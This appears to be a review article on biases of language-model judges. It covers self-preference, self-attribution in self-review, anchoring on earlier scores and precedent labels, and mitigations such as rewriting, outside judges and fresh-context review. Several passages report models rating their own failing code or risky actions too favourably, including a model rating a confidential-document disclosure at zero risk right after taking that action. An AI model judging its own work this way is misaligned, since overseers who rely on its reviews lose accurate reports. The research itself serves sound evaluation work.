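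Objective criteria did not prevent self-preference, although smaller tests on IFEval suggested that it was worse when judges compared two answers directly. GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code compares two uncommon kinds of error, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the code criteria correctly. The mistakes in its own code may also be subtler than those in weaker models' code. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how hard it was to judge, GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two hardest groups, 7 in the next and zero in the easiest. Difficulty therefore explains some of the effect, but apparently not all of it.

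On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100, relative to how it scored the other models. That could change the ranking of closely matched models.

The study also tested the recognition and familiarity accounts on the nine judges with open weights. Even among the most predictable code, judges wrongly passed their own failing code 1.48 times as often as other models' failing code, so familiarity did not fully explain the preference. The ratio was 1.88 when a judge identified its own code and 0.72 when it did not. This fits the recognition account, but a judge might also claim code as its own because it believes the code is correct.

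GPT-oss-120B was even more lenient with code by GPT-5, which comes from the same developer, than with its own. Its ratio for GPT-5's failures was 8.95. Shared beliefs could also explain this, or GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to spot.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers of apparently equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2,000 answers by 20 models on a ten-point scale, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer from such pairs, then subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't include the judge's answers. More capable judges were often no less biased than weaker ones, and some were more biased.

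The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average for the same answer, so many of the "equal" pairs probably differed in quality. Random scoring errors should largely cancel out over many pairs, but a preference that both scorers share would not. Yang, Hu and colleagues also found that having judges compare answers on one criterion at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. A developer can do this without rewriting the answers.

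### Disguising the author by rewriting

If judges favour answers they recognise, a developer could disguise the writing. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this with multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason. Another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, and the judge then compared that answer with a competitor's. Mahbub and Feng looked at cases where the judge was wrong and the competitor was right.

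The table shows the results for four of the judges. The recognition figures cover all cases, including those where the judge's own answer was right.

| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong: before → after | Self-recognition: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
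| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

Replacing two words made every judge more accurate in these cases, but most of the harmful self-preference remained. The link to recognition is also weaker than it first appears, because Mistral improved most but hardly ever identified its own answers even before the change. The familiarity account also predicts the improvement, since a synonym the judge would not have chosen makes the text less predictable to it.

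Mahbub and Feng checked whether the synonyms had made the answers worse. Human annotators compared 500 answers with their reworded versions and showed no clear preference. Judges that had written neither answer also changed their verdicts much less than judges assessing their own work.

The researchers then had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to fall again, but it rose. Their explanation is that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. It had usually picked its own answer because it believed it was correct, and rewording the other answer doesn't change that belief.

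A further test swapped the reasoning between the judge's option and its rival's. The three stronger judges moved towards the correct option when it came with their own reasoning, but the two weaker ones didn't. Mahbub and Feng take this as evidence that style influences strong judges as well as belief does. The evidence is not decisive, because a strong model may also write better arguments for a correct option than its rival did.

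The paraphrasing result has other possible explanations. The judge rewrote only the rival's answer, and may have weakened an argument it disagreed with. Its own answer was unchanged, so that answer may still have been more familiar to the judge. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a neutral rewrite of both answers would fail.

Chen, Wang and colleagues came closer to that by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style. With the attractive style, Llama-3.1-8B's bias score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 3.3 to 1.4. But a capable rewriter may also improve the weaker model's answers. A judge that tossed a coin would pick its own answers 50% of the time, so if they deserved to win 8% of comparisons before rewriting and 25% afterwards, its bias score would fall from 42 to 25 without any change in its judging. The researchers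 checked that numerical representations of the texts' meaning stayed similar, but this check could easily miss a changed number or a repaired step in an argument.

What rewriting can achieve depends on why the judge favours itself:

| Reason for the apparent self-preference | What rewriting both answers could do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The judge recognises its style | Hide the clues to authorship | Content and structure may still identify the author |
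| The judge finds its own text familiar | Make both texts similarly predictable | The rewriter's style may itself favour some answers |
| The judge shares the answer's mistaken belief | Nothing, if the meaning stays the same | The judge needs tests or a reference answer |
| The judge cannot tell which answer is right | Nothing | The task needs a more capable judge |

A developer who uses rewriting should rewrite both answers in the same way, using a model that is neither the judge nor one of the models being compared. Rewriting only the judge's own answer makes the judge less likely to choose it, whether it is right or wrong. When Mahbub and Feng included cases where the judge's own answer was correct, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

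The greater risk is that rewriting changes what the judge should assess. Rewriting makes no sense if the rubric covers clarity or style, and in a mathematical proof a small change of wording can introduce or remove an error. Code is safer to rewrite when the rubric covers only whether it works. Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle programs, ran the original tests on them, and discarded the 2% that gave different results. In most comparisons, Llama-3.3-70B then picked a rival's program more often when it was better than its own. For example, when its own program was wrong, its accuracy against GPT-4o rose from 39% to 50%.

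For prose, the developer can ask outside judges to score a sample of answers before and after rewriting. If the scores change, rewriting has probably altered the quality, and a human reader can check the same sample for lost or added claims.

### Judges from other families

Using a judge that didn't write any of the answers is simpler than disguising them. The judge should also come from a different model family than the answers' authors. GPT-5 was 11.9 times as likely to wrongly pass failed code from GPT-oss-120B as failed code from other families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies panels in which no judge scores its own output, and treats family as the remaining source of bias.

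An outside judge may be less capable, however. Chen, Wei and colleagues found strong correlations (0.71 to 0.90) between a model's accuracy at solving tasks and its accuracy at judging them. If the best available model is a competitor, excluding it may replace a biased judge with one that makes more mistakes, though that can still be the better choice for a ranking.

Several judges can vote instead. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five models from different families. On LiveCodeBench, this reduced the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20.15 to 4.18, and for Claude Sonnet's from 1.78 to 1.29. GPT-5 was one of the five voters, but the remaining bias may not have come only from its vote, because judges from different families made some of the same mistakes.

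The researchers showed this using criteria that every author had failed. The correct verdict in these cases is always "no", so judges can agree more than chance only if they tend to pass the same failures. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. Alpha was 0.31 for IFEval, based on only 60 verdict items, and 0.15 for LiveCodeBench, based on 1,850. Pombal and colleagues also examined whether more varied committees had less self-preference, but they averaged the members' individual ratios instead of measuring the committees' votes, so we can't tell from that analysis how much mixing model families helps.

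Models from different developers can also share training data. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same 200,000 conversations. The models' bias scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their developers had trained separately. Each model had apparently become less inclined to favour itself over the other. But neither is necessarily a neutral judge of a third model, because both may now favour the style of the conversations they learned from. Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that judges also favour models trained on text the judges generated. A developer who doesn't know how the models were trained can't rule out these biases by checking the models' names.

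Excluding each competitor's own family also means that different panels score different competitors. Suppose five models from separate families judge one another, and one model gives every answer a point more than the other judges do. This raises the other four models' averages by 0.25, because it is one of the four judges on each of their panels. Its own average doesn't rise, so it falls 0.25 behind for reasons unrelated to its answers. The developer can avoid this by using the same outside judges for every competitor. If there aren't enough outside judges, the developer can use answers that all the judges scored to estimate how harshly each one tends to score, and adjust for it before averaging.

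## Models reviewing their own work

Deleting the author's name can hide authorship from an outside judge, but not from a model reviewing its own work in the conversation that produced it. The work appears in a turn marked as the assistant's, often below the reasoning that led to it, and the model has already committed to the answer by giving it. Developers still request reviews this way because it is convenient to ask a coding agent "is this patch correct?" as soon as it finishes. It can also be cheaper, since the software can reuse its stored calculations for the conversation so far.

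Moving the work to a fresh context removes only the conversation, so comparing the verdicts from the two settings shows how the conversation affects them.

### The same work inside and outside the conversation

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for self-attribution bias, which is a model's tendency to rate the same work as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own. The models gave their ratings in the same turn as the work, in a later turn or in a fresh context. The researchers also varied the source of the work. The model had just produced some of it, while some came from another model or a person but appeared in the conversation as if the model had written it.

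The clearest results concern code. The models wrote patches for problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The benchmark's tests then showed which patches worked. To get enough failures, the researchers chose problems that a weaker model could not solve.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the ratings separate passing from failing patches. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The AUROC was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, 0.92 when it rated them in a later turn of the conversation in which it wrote them, and 0.89 when it rated them in the same turn.

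GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of passing ones. Changing the pass mark can't fully correct this, because some bad patches now score as high as good ones. Adding a point to every rating would have left their order, and so the AUROC, unchanged, and a developer could have compensated by raising the pass mark.

The problem disappeared when the judge had not written the code. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same two self-review formats, and its AUROC was 0.99 in both. Across pairs of models, the inflation was concentrated in cases where the judge and author were the same. This rules out the self-review prompts alone as the cause, since they would then inflate ratings of anyone's code. A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of patches it didn't write will therefore probably see nothing wrong. The bias appears only once the reviewer checks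 its own patches, and by then the developer may have chosen a pass mark that lets too many failures through.

The experiment doesn't establish why the model gives its own patches special treatment. It may recognise them, or they may be familiar to it, which Wataoka and colleagues measured with perplexity. But familiarity alone can't be the cause, because the patches were just as familiar in the fresh context.

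Results with supplied work were less predictable outside coding. In 200 computer-use scenarios, including phishing emails and genuine system notifications, models underestimated risks even though they had not produced the actions. But when models rated the harmfulness of supplied essays, only three of the ten shifted in their own favour on average, and Gemma 3 27B became 2.4 points harsher. A test on supplied examples could therefore make self-review look better or worse than it is.

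In safety reviews, the bias can reverse a decision. In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 when it saw the action in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just taken the action itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before rating code had no consistent effect on the bias. All these tasks were short, so the size of the effect in agent sessions lasting hours is unknown.

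### Stated and implied authorship

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether simply telling a model that it wrote something has the same effect. They placed insecure patches in a fresh context and either attributed them to the judge, attributed them to another model, or named no author. Each judge's average ratings typically differed by no more than 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and the researchers concluded that explicit statements of authorship matter little. This seems to contradict Chae and colleagues, who found a clear effect of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale when they labelled work as the judge's own or another model's.

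The two effects are closer in size than their descriptions suggest. Half a point is 5% of a scale from 0 to 10, and 0.43 points is about 7% of the six-point range of a scale from 1 to 7. Chae and colleagues collected 4,800 ratings to find out whether labels had any effect, and with that many ratings a small effect is unmistakable. Khullar and colleagues compared the effect of stated authorship with the much larger shifts that the conversation produced, which make it look negligible.

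Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the task. A judge can find a security flaw by reading the code, but a collection of story ingredients has no correct score, so a label has more room to influence the one it gets. With research proposals, Chae and colleagues found a label effect of only about 2% of the scale. Their experiments didn't include implicit cues, such as an answer's position in the conversation, so they don't show whether those cues have a stronger effect than labels.

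A 5% shift can reorder closely matched models in a benchmark, so developers should still leave out statements of authorship. But deleting "you wrote this" from a self-review prompt has little effect if the work remains in the assistant's turn.

Stated authorship had a larger effect in an experiment on whether a model keeps its first answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked again, with the model's first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". The same message included advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with the first answer, disagreed or offered no opinion. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when it couldn't. It never changed its answer when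 the first choice was visible and the advice offered no opinion.

The model's confidence in its choice rose by about 21 percentage points when it saw that choice, although seeing it gave the model no new evidence about the city. The model was not just copying the answer it was shown. In an easier task, it changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced its correct first answer with a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was right.

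The researchers next told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. Here, only the model's own visible answer acted as an anchor. A statement about authorship may therefore matter more when the model would otherwise stick to its own earlier choice than when the statement only introduces a piece of work.

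Hiding the first answer also left Gemma too easily swayed by criticism. Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's confidence with the value that Bayes' theorem gives for advice of the stated accuracy. When the advice disagreed and the first answer was hidden, Gemma adjusted its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, leaving it 30 points too low on average. When the answer was visible, its confidence ended up 9 points too high. The model's tendency to keep its own answer had counteracted its overreaction to criticism. A developer who hides a model's earlier answer should therefore also hide any critic's opinion, at least until the model has answered again.

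### The self-correction blind spot

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes performed worse after trying. Blinding can help when a model leaves an error in place because it doesn't apply what it knows, but not when it lacks the knowledge to fix it.

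*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the model's own partial reply, which it then continued, or in the user's message, which it then answered. The questions ranged from trivial ones to multi-step mathematics. If a model reached the right answer only when the error was in the user's message, it had the knowledge to correct the error but failed to use it on its own reply.

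Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's turn) / (accuracy when it is in the user's turn).

For example, one 8-billion-parameter model recovered from 90.6% of simple errors in the user's turn and 46.2% of those in its own, which gives a blind spot of 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 49%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

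These figures are weak evidence of how often self-review fails in practice, because Tsui planted the errors. Models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of the mistakes they had actually made and left uncorrected when those mistakes were presented as the user's. They therefore knew enough to fix at least that share. The rest may include many errors that the models would miss in any context.

The model is also in the middle of a turn when it continues its own reply but starting a new one when it answers the user, and the experiment can't separate this difference from authorship. Tsui therefore attributes the blind spot to the conversational role of the text and makes no claim about who the model believes wrote it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, even though the error was still in the model's own turn.

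This suggests that the models could correct themselves but had been trained on few examples of correction. In the ordinary instruction datasets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets generated by reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B further on only 5,306 examples of this kind reduced its blind spot by 76%.

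Much has changed since Huang and colleagues wrote. Reasoning models have only a small blind spot in Tsui's tests, and some correct errors slightly more often in their own turn than in the user's. But self-attribution bias persisted in the reasoning models Khullar and colleagues tested, including GPT-5. Noticing a slip while working on a problem is a different task from grading the finished solution, so a model can get better at the first without getting better at the second.

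### Checking facts without seeing the draft

One way to blind a self-reviewer is to hide the draft while it checks the facts. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) describe a four-step procedure for this in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test the draft's claims, answers those questions without seeing the draft, and then revises the draft using the answers.

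The versions of the procedure differ in what the model sees at the third step. In the joint version, it writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in view. In the two-step version, it answers the questions in a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft. The factored version goes further and gives each question its own prompt, so that no answer can influence another. In the last version, factor+revise, the model also explicitly compares each answer with the draft before rewriting the draft.

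The researchers tested this on biographies written by Llama 65B, an early open model. They scored each biography with FactScore, which automatically measures the percentage of a text's claims that reference material supports. Multiplying that percentage by the number of claims gives a rough count of supported claims.

| Version | FactScore | Claims per biography | Supported (approx.) | Unsupported (approx.) |
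|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Hiding the draft while the model answered raised the score by about three points over the joint version. Then letting the model see the draft again and explicitly compare its answers with it added nearly eight more, so the best version combined blinding with later unmasking. The table also shows that the procedure worked mainly by deleting false claims. The final biographies contained slightly fewer supported claims than the drafts, but less than half as many unsupported ones.

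In a second test, the model had to name people in a given profession who were born in a given city. Only about 17% of the names in its original lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of questions correctly when asked about each person separately. It often had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it when writing the list. The share of correct names rose to 29% with the joint version, 36% with the two-step version and 32% with the factored version. Hiding the draft helped on these lists, but separating the questions from one another brought no further gain.

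A yes-or-no checking question can reveal what the draft claimed. Asking "Where was she born?" instead of "Was she born in Boston?" keeps the claim out of the question. On a harder set of lists, the factored version reached 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues also saw examples in which ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

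The procedure's only source of information is the model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model may confirm something false it has learned, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. Letting the model look up each answer would address this, and the draft can stay hidden during the lookup.

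### Reviewing in a fresh context

Many kinds of work can't be broken down into factual questions. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the simpler remedy of giving a finished piece of work to the same model in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean, made up of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. The model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

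The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reported faults that match a planted error) with recall (the share of planted errors found). The last column gives the *p*-value for the difference from fresh-context review, corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Review | What the reviewer sees besides the work | F1 | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Nothing | 28.6% | |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 27.1% | 0.26 |
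| Fresh context with request | The original request | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.7% | 0.004 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. A second review was more useful in a fresh context than in the original session, but the experiment doesn't show that fresh-context review beats a single self-review. Song made that claim in the first version of the paper. While preparing a later study, Song found that most of the findings recorded for one self-review run appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file. They might not have been genuine model output, so Song excluded the run, and the difference was no longer significant. Fresh-context review had also come first in only one of its three runs.

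Several other features of the experiment make even the significant result hard to interpret. Reviewers in the original session wrote in Korean, while those in a fresh context wrote in English. The model may review better in English, but the program that matched findings to planted errors looked for Korean keywords, which would lower the scores of English reviews. The program also counted any real but unplanted error as a false alarm.

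The design may also have understated the benefit of a fresh context. The errors were inserted in separate sessions, so a reviewer in the original conversation was looking for mistakes it hadn't made. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models rated work exactly as they had produced it. Their comparison is better evidence that models judge their work more accurately outside the original conversation, at least for code, because it used the models' own failures and used tests to determine which patches worked.

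A fresh context doesn't give the reviewer any new knowledge. When Song used the method on the paper itself, a fresh session found 15 errors in the draft but missed invented or incorrect author names in seven of the 15 references. A later session focused on the references caught them.

A different model can bring different knowledge. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models review the same 30 pieces. A fresh Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer.

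The overlap between reviews suggests the same conclusion. On average, two fresh Claude reviews shared 52% of the errors that either of them found, and a fresh Claude review shared 60% with one from the original session. Changing the context apparently had little effect on which errors Claude noticed. The overlap was 46% with GPT-5.4 and 37% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lower overlap can also result when one reviewer finds fewer errors, as Flash did, so these figures are only suggestive.

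### What the reviewer still needs to know

A reviewer that sees only the finished work can check whether it is consistent and runs, but not whether it is what the user asked for. Suppose a user asks for a program that works without any other software installed, and the author writes a long function to replace a standard package. A reviewer that doesn't know the constraint may report the function as needless complexity. If the author ignores the constraint and uses the package, the same reviewer will see nothing wrong.

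In Song's results, some reviewers scored higher without the request, but none of the differences is established. Claude scored 28.6% without it and 23.8% with it, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.0% and 26.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.0% and 24.0%, while GPT-5.4 scored about the same either way. Most of Flash's gain disappears if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. The planted errors were mainly factual mistakes, contradictions and omissions, many of which a careful reader can find from the work alone. Measuring how much the request helps would require different errors, such as a program that runs perfectly but breaks one of the user's conditions.

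In the experiment by Khullar and colleagues, the prompt for fresh-context reviewers contained the patch and a description of the software issue, which served as the specification. With this prompt, GPT-5 separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly. A reviewer can therefore know what the work is for without seeing the conversation that produced it.

To arrange this, a developer has to sort the conversation into what the reviewer needs and what only argues for the work:

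| Material in the conversation | What the reviewer loses without it | How to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request and later changes | Whether the work does what the user wanted | In the user's own words, with superseded instructions removed |
| Constraints, such as software versions or a time limit | Why an odd-looking choice may be necessary | As a list that says who set each constraint |
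| Test results and error messages | Direct evidence of whether the work functions | As raw output, or by letting the reviewer run the tests |
| Reasons for choices and failed alternatives | Which apparent improvements the author has already tried | After the first verdict, as claims to check |
| The author's opinion of the work | Nothing it needs | Leave it out |

The author model shouldn't write this summary if the developer can avoid it. A model that describes the task after finishing it may leave out a requirement it missed. Copying the user's messages is safer. If they are too long, a separate session can extract the requirements from them without seeing the assistant's replies. A specification written before the work begins is best, because nobody can yet adapt it to the result.

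The author sometimes discovers a constraint only during the work, for instance that a database rejects dates before 1970. The reviewer needs to know this, but the author could be wrong about it. The developer can pass on the error message that revealed the constraint, or present the constraint as an assumption for the reviewer to test. The reviewer can then check whether the database really rejects those dates. An assurance from the author that it handled the dates correctly would only give the reviewer a conclusion to accept.

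An author's reasons for design choices are the hardest to classify because they can both inform a reviewer and persuade it. Here too, the reviewer can give its verdict first, then read the reasons and mark which findings it would withdraw. If it withdraws a finding because the reasons mention a constraint that the summary omitted, the developer should add that constraint to the summary and run the review again in a new session. If the reasons contain no new fact, the original finding should stand until someone has checked it.

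## Earlier scores, other judges' votes and the consequences of a verdict

A judge with a fresh context doesn't see the conversation that produced a piece of work, but software often adds earlier verdicts to its prompt. When an answer scores below the pass mark, a program may send it for revision and then ask a judge to grade the new version with the old score in the prompt. Other programs show the judge similar past cases, the votes of other judges, or a note on what will happen to the model it is grading.

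### A previous score in the prompt

Kapetanovic and colleagues measured how much an old score changes a new one. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 answers of moderate to good quality, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models graded these answers from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In the first condition, the researchers gave the graders only the task, the answer and the rubric. In the second, they also told the graders that the answer was a revision. In the third, they added an attempt number and a previous score drawn at random from 0 to 3.99. They kept this score below the pass mark because an answer that had passed would not be graded again.

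The answers were identical in all three conditions, so a judge that assessed only the text would give the same average score in each. Each model graded each answer 100 times per condition at four randomness settings, which produced 185,271 valid evaluations. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in score (95% interval) | Change in pass rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
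| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to 0.038) | +4.2 (not significant) |

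Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores. Small drops could matter near the pass mark. GPT-4.1's average score fell by less than half a point, but its pass rate fell by 14 percentage points. The average drop was about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers but only 0.05 for code review. With five answers per task, this is weak evidence that code is safer to judge this way.

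GPT-4.1 gave one creative-writing answer an average of 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 when told the answer was a revision, and 4.36 when it also saw a previous score. Whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. The probability that GPT-4.1's grade began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to nearly 100%. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like response, because the judge reacted to the presence of a failing score but hardly to its size.

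The pattern isn't general. When GPT-4.1 graded a summary, the score it gave rose by 0.27 for each additional point in the previous score, which is ordinary anchoring. A straight line through those results implies that a previous score of 1.0 lowered the summary's score by about 0.8 points, and one of 3.9 lowered it by less than 0.1. The third condition also added the attempt number, so the previous score may not account for the whole effect.

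Claiming that someone had revised the creative-writing answer lowered GPT-4.1's score for it by 0.2, though the claim might be expected to raise the score by suggesting extra work. Lukassen and colleagues used the CALM set of bias tests but left out its test of whether judges favour refined answers, because typed decision models don't write answers to refine.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used data from a company that checks messaging campaigns against its rules. People had labelled 441 samples as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older model, Llama-3-8B, had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of these errors when it saw no metadata, 22.97% when told that this was a revision, and 11.26% when it saw the old wrong label. A second opinion is useful mainly when it differs from the first, and showing the old label removed about half of the corrections.

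The researchers inserted a wrong label into the prompts for the 219 samples that the older model had classified correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these samples fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the wrong label on 17 (10.18%) of the 167 samples it had classified correctly without a label.

### Telling the judge to ignore it

The researchers tried two additional instructions with GPT-4.1. One told the model to analyse the answer step by step before giving a verdict, and the other told it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata.

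| Instruction | Change in score, one summary | Old errors corrected: label hidden → shown | Correct verdicts changed to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | 21.6% → 11.3% | 17 of 167 (10.2%) |
| Reason step by step | −0.63 | 36.9% → 22.5% | 20 of 149 (13.4%) |
| Ignore the metadata | −0.46 | 29.7% → 22.5% | 7 of 163 (4.3%) |

Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4.1 find old errors when the label was hidden, but it lost much of that gain when it saw the label.

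The warning had mixed results. In the summary test, GPT-4.1 stopped following the size of the previous score but still marked the answer down by as much as before. With the compliance data, the warning eliminated the average loss of accuracy on samples that the older model had classified correctly. On samples the older model had misclassified, showing the label still reduced the correction rate by seven percentage points, so deleting the label worked better than adding a warning even on this task. These results come from one model, one summary and one company's data.

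### When an earlier score is real evidence

An earlier score can be informative, especially if individual judges are unreliable. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which seeing earlier scores helped human raters calibrate their own. The previous scores in their experiment were random, but the prompt presented them as genuine, so a judge that lowered its mark was not necessarily irrational. The compliance test showed judges only wrong labels, so it measured the harm from a misleading label but not the benefit of a correct one.

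This objection is sound, but it doesn't explain all the results. A rational judge would treat an earlier score of 3.9 as much more favorable evidence than a 1.0, but GPT-4.1 treated them alike on the creative-writing answer. In a revision loop, the old score also belongs to an earlier draft, so it is out of date if the author has since fixed the fault.

When the earlier score is for the same answer, the developer already has it and can combine it with the new one. Suppose two judges make independent errors, each with a variance of 1. If neither sees the other's score, the error variance of their average is 0.5.

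Now suppose the second judge sees the first score and gives it half the weight in its own score. The second judge's reported error becomes ½*e*₁ + ½*e*₂. Averaging the two reported scores gives an error of ¾*e*₁ + ¼*e*₂, with a variance of 9/16 + 1/16, or 0.625, so the average is less accurate than before. The judges also appear to agree more, because the gap between their scores shrinks from *e*₁ − *e*₂ to ½(*e*₁ − *e*₂).

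The second judge's reported score has an error variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the same as the average of two blind scores. The loss comes from averaging in the first score again when the second judge has already used it. A developer who kept only the second judge's score would lose nothing, provided one half is the right weight. If the second judge gave the first score a weight of nine-tenths, the error variance of its reported score would be 0.82. Developers rarely know what weight a judge gives to an earlier score, and the results above suggest that it varies by model and task. With blind scores, they can choose the weight themselves.

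A judge deciding whether a revision fixed a particular fault needs a description of the fault, but not the earlier score.

### Past cases as precedents

A judge can also see verdicts on other items. Some companies retrieve similar past decisions and show them to a model that decides refund requests or insurance claims, so that it treats similar customers alike. Yao, Yang and colleagues (*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, 2026) separated the facts of past cases from the decisions recorded for them.

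One experiment used 65 requests written under paraphrases of nine public policies, such as the game shop Steam's refund rules. They were chosen as close calls because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved each one in some of four attempts and denied it in others. Each request was shown with three past cases, which were near-copies of it with a few details changed. Switching only the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 31.3 to 52.0) and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7 points. One customer wanted a refund because an update had removed a game's online mode. DeepSeek approved this request in none of six attempts when the past cases were marked as denied, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approved.

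The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the 65 requests.

| Recorded decisions | Past cases that merited approval | Past cases that merited denial |
|---|---|---|
| "Approve" | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| "Deny" | 5.6% | 28.7% |

A borderline request apparently looked weaker next to stronger cases. This could be a reasonable correction if the comparison exposed real defects. To check, three people judged 40 of the requests independently and then agreed on an answer for each. The facts lowered approval about as much for requests they would approve (−24.6 points) as for those they would deny (−23.3). The intervals are wide, but the comparison evidently lowered approval of some requests that deserved approval.

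DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the requests when it saw no past cases. When it saw correctly labelled past cases, it approved 44.1% with one kind and 28.7% with the other. Past cases can therefore shift a judge's overall standard even when their labels are correct.

Recorded decisions had a larger effect when the past cases were more similar to the request being decided. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect fell from 42.7 points to 9.0 (0.0 to 16.5), while the effect of the facts remained at −22.3. The decisions recorded in these less similar cases moved requests that had not been selected as close calls by only about 4 points. On a separate set of invented policies, the effect was 37.5 points when DeepSeek reasoned before deciding and 55.1 when it did not.

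The case for hiding precedents is weaker than the case for hiding an old score, because past decisions may be part of the standard the judge should apply when a policy leaves room for discretion. But one wrongly recorded decision can lead to more wrong decisions. Yao and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a model decides each retrieved case again from its facts, and the new decision replaces the stored one. The safeguard missed its planned target of reducing the influence of wrong labels by 70%, partly because the checking model introduced new errors.

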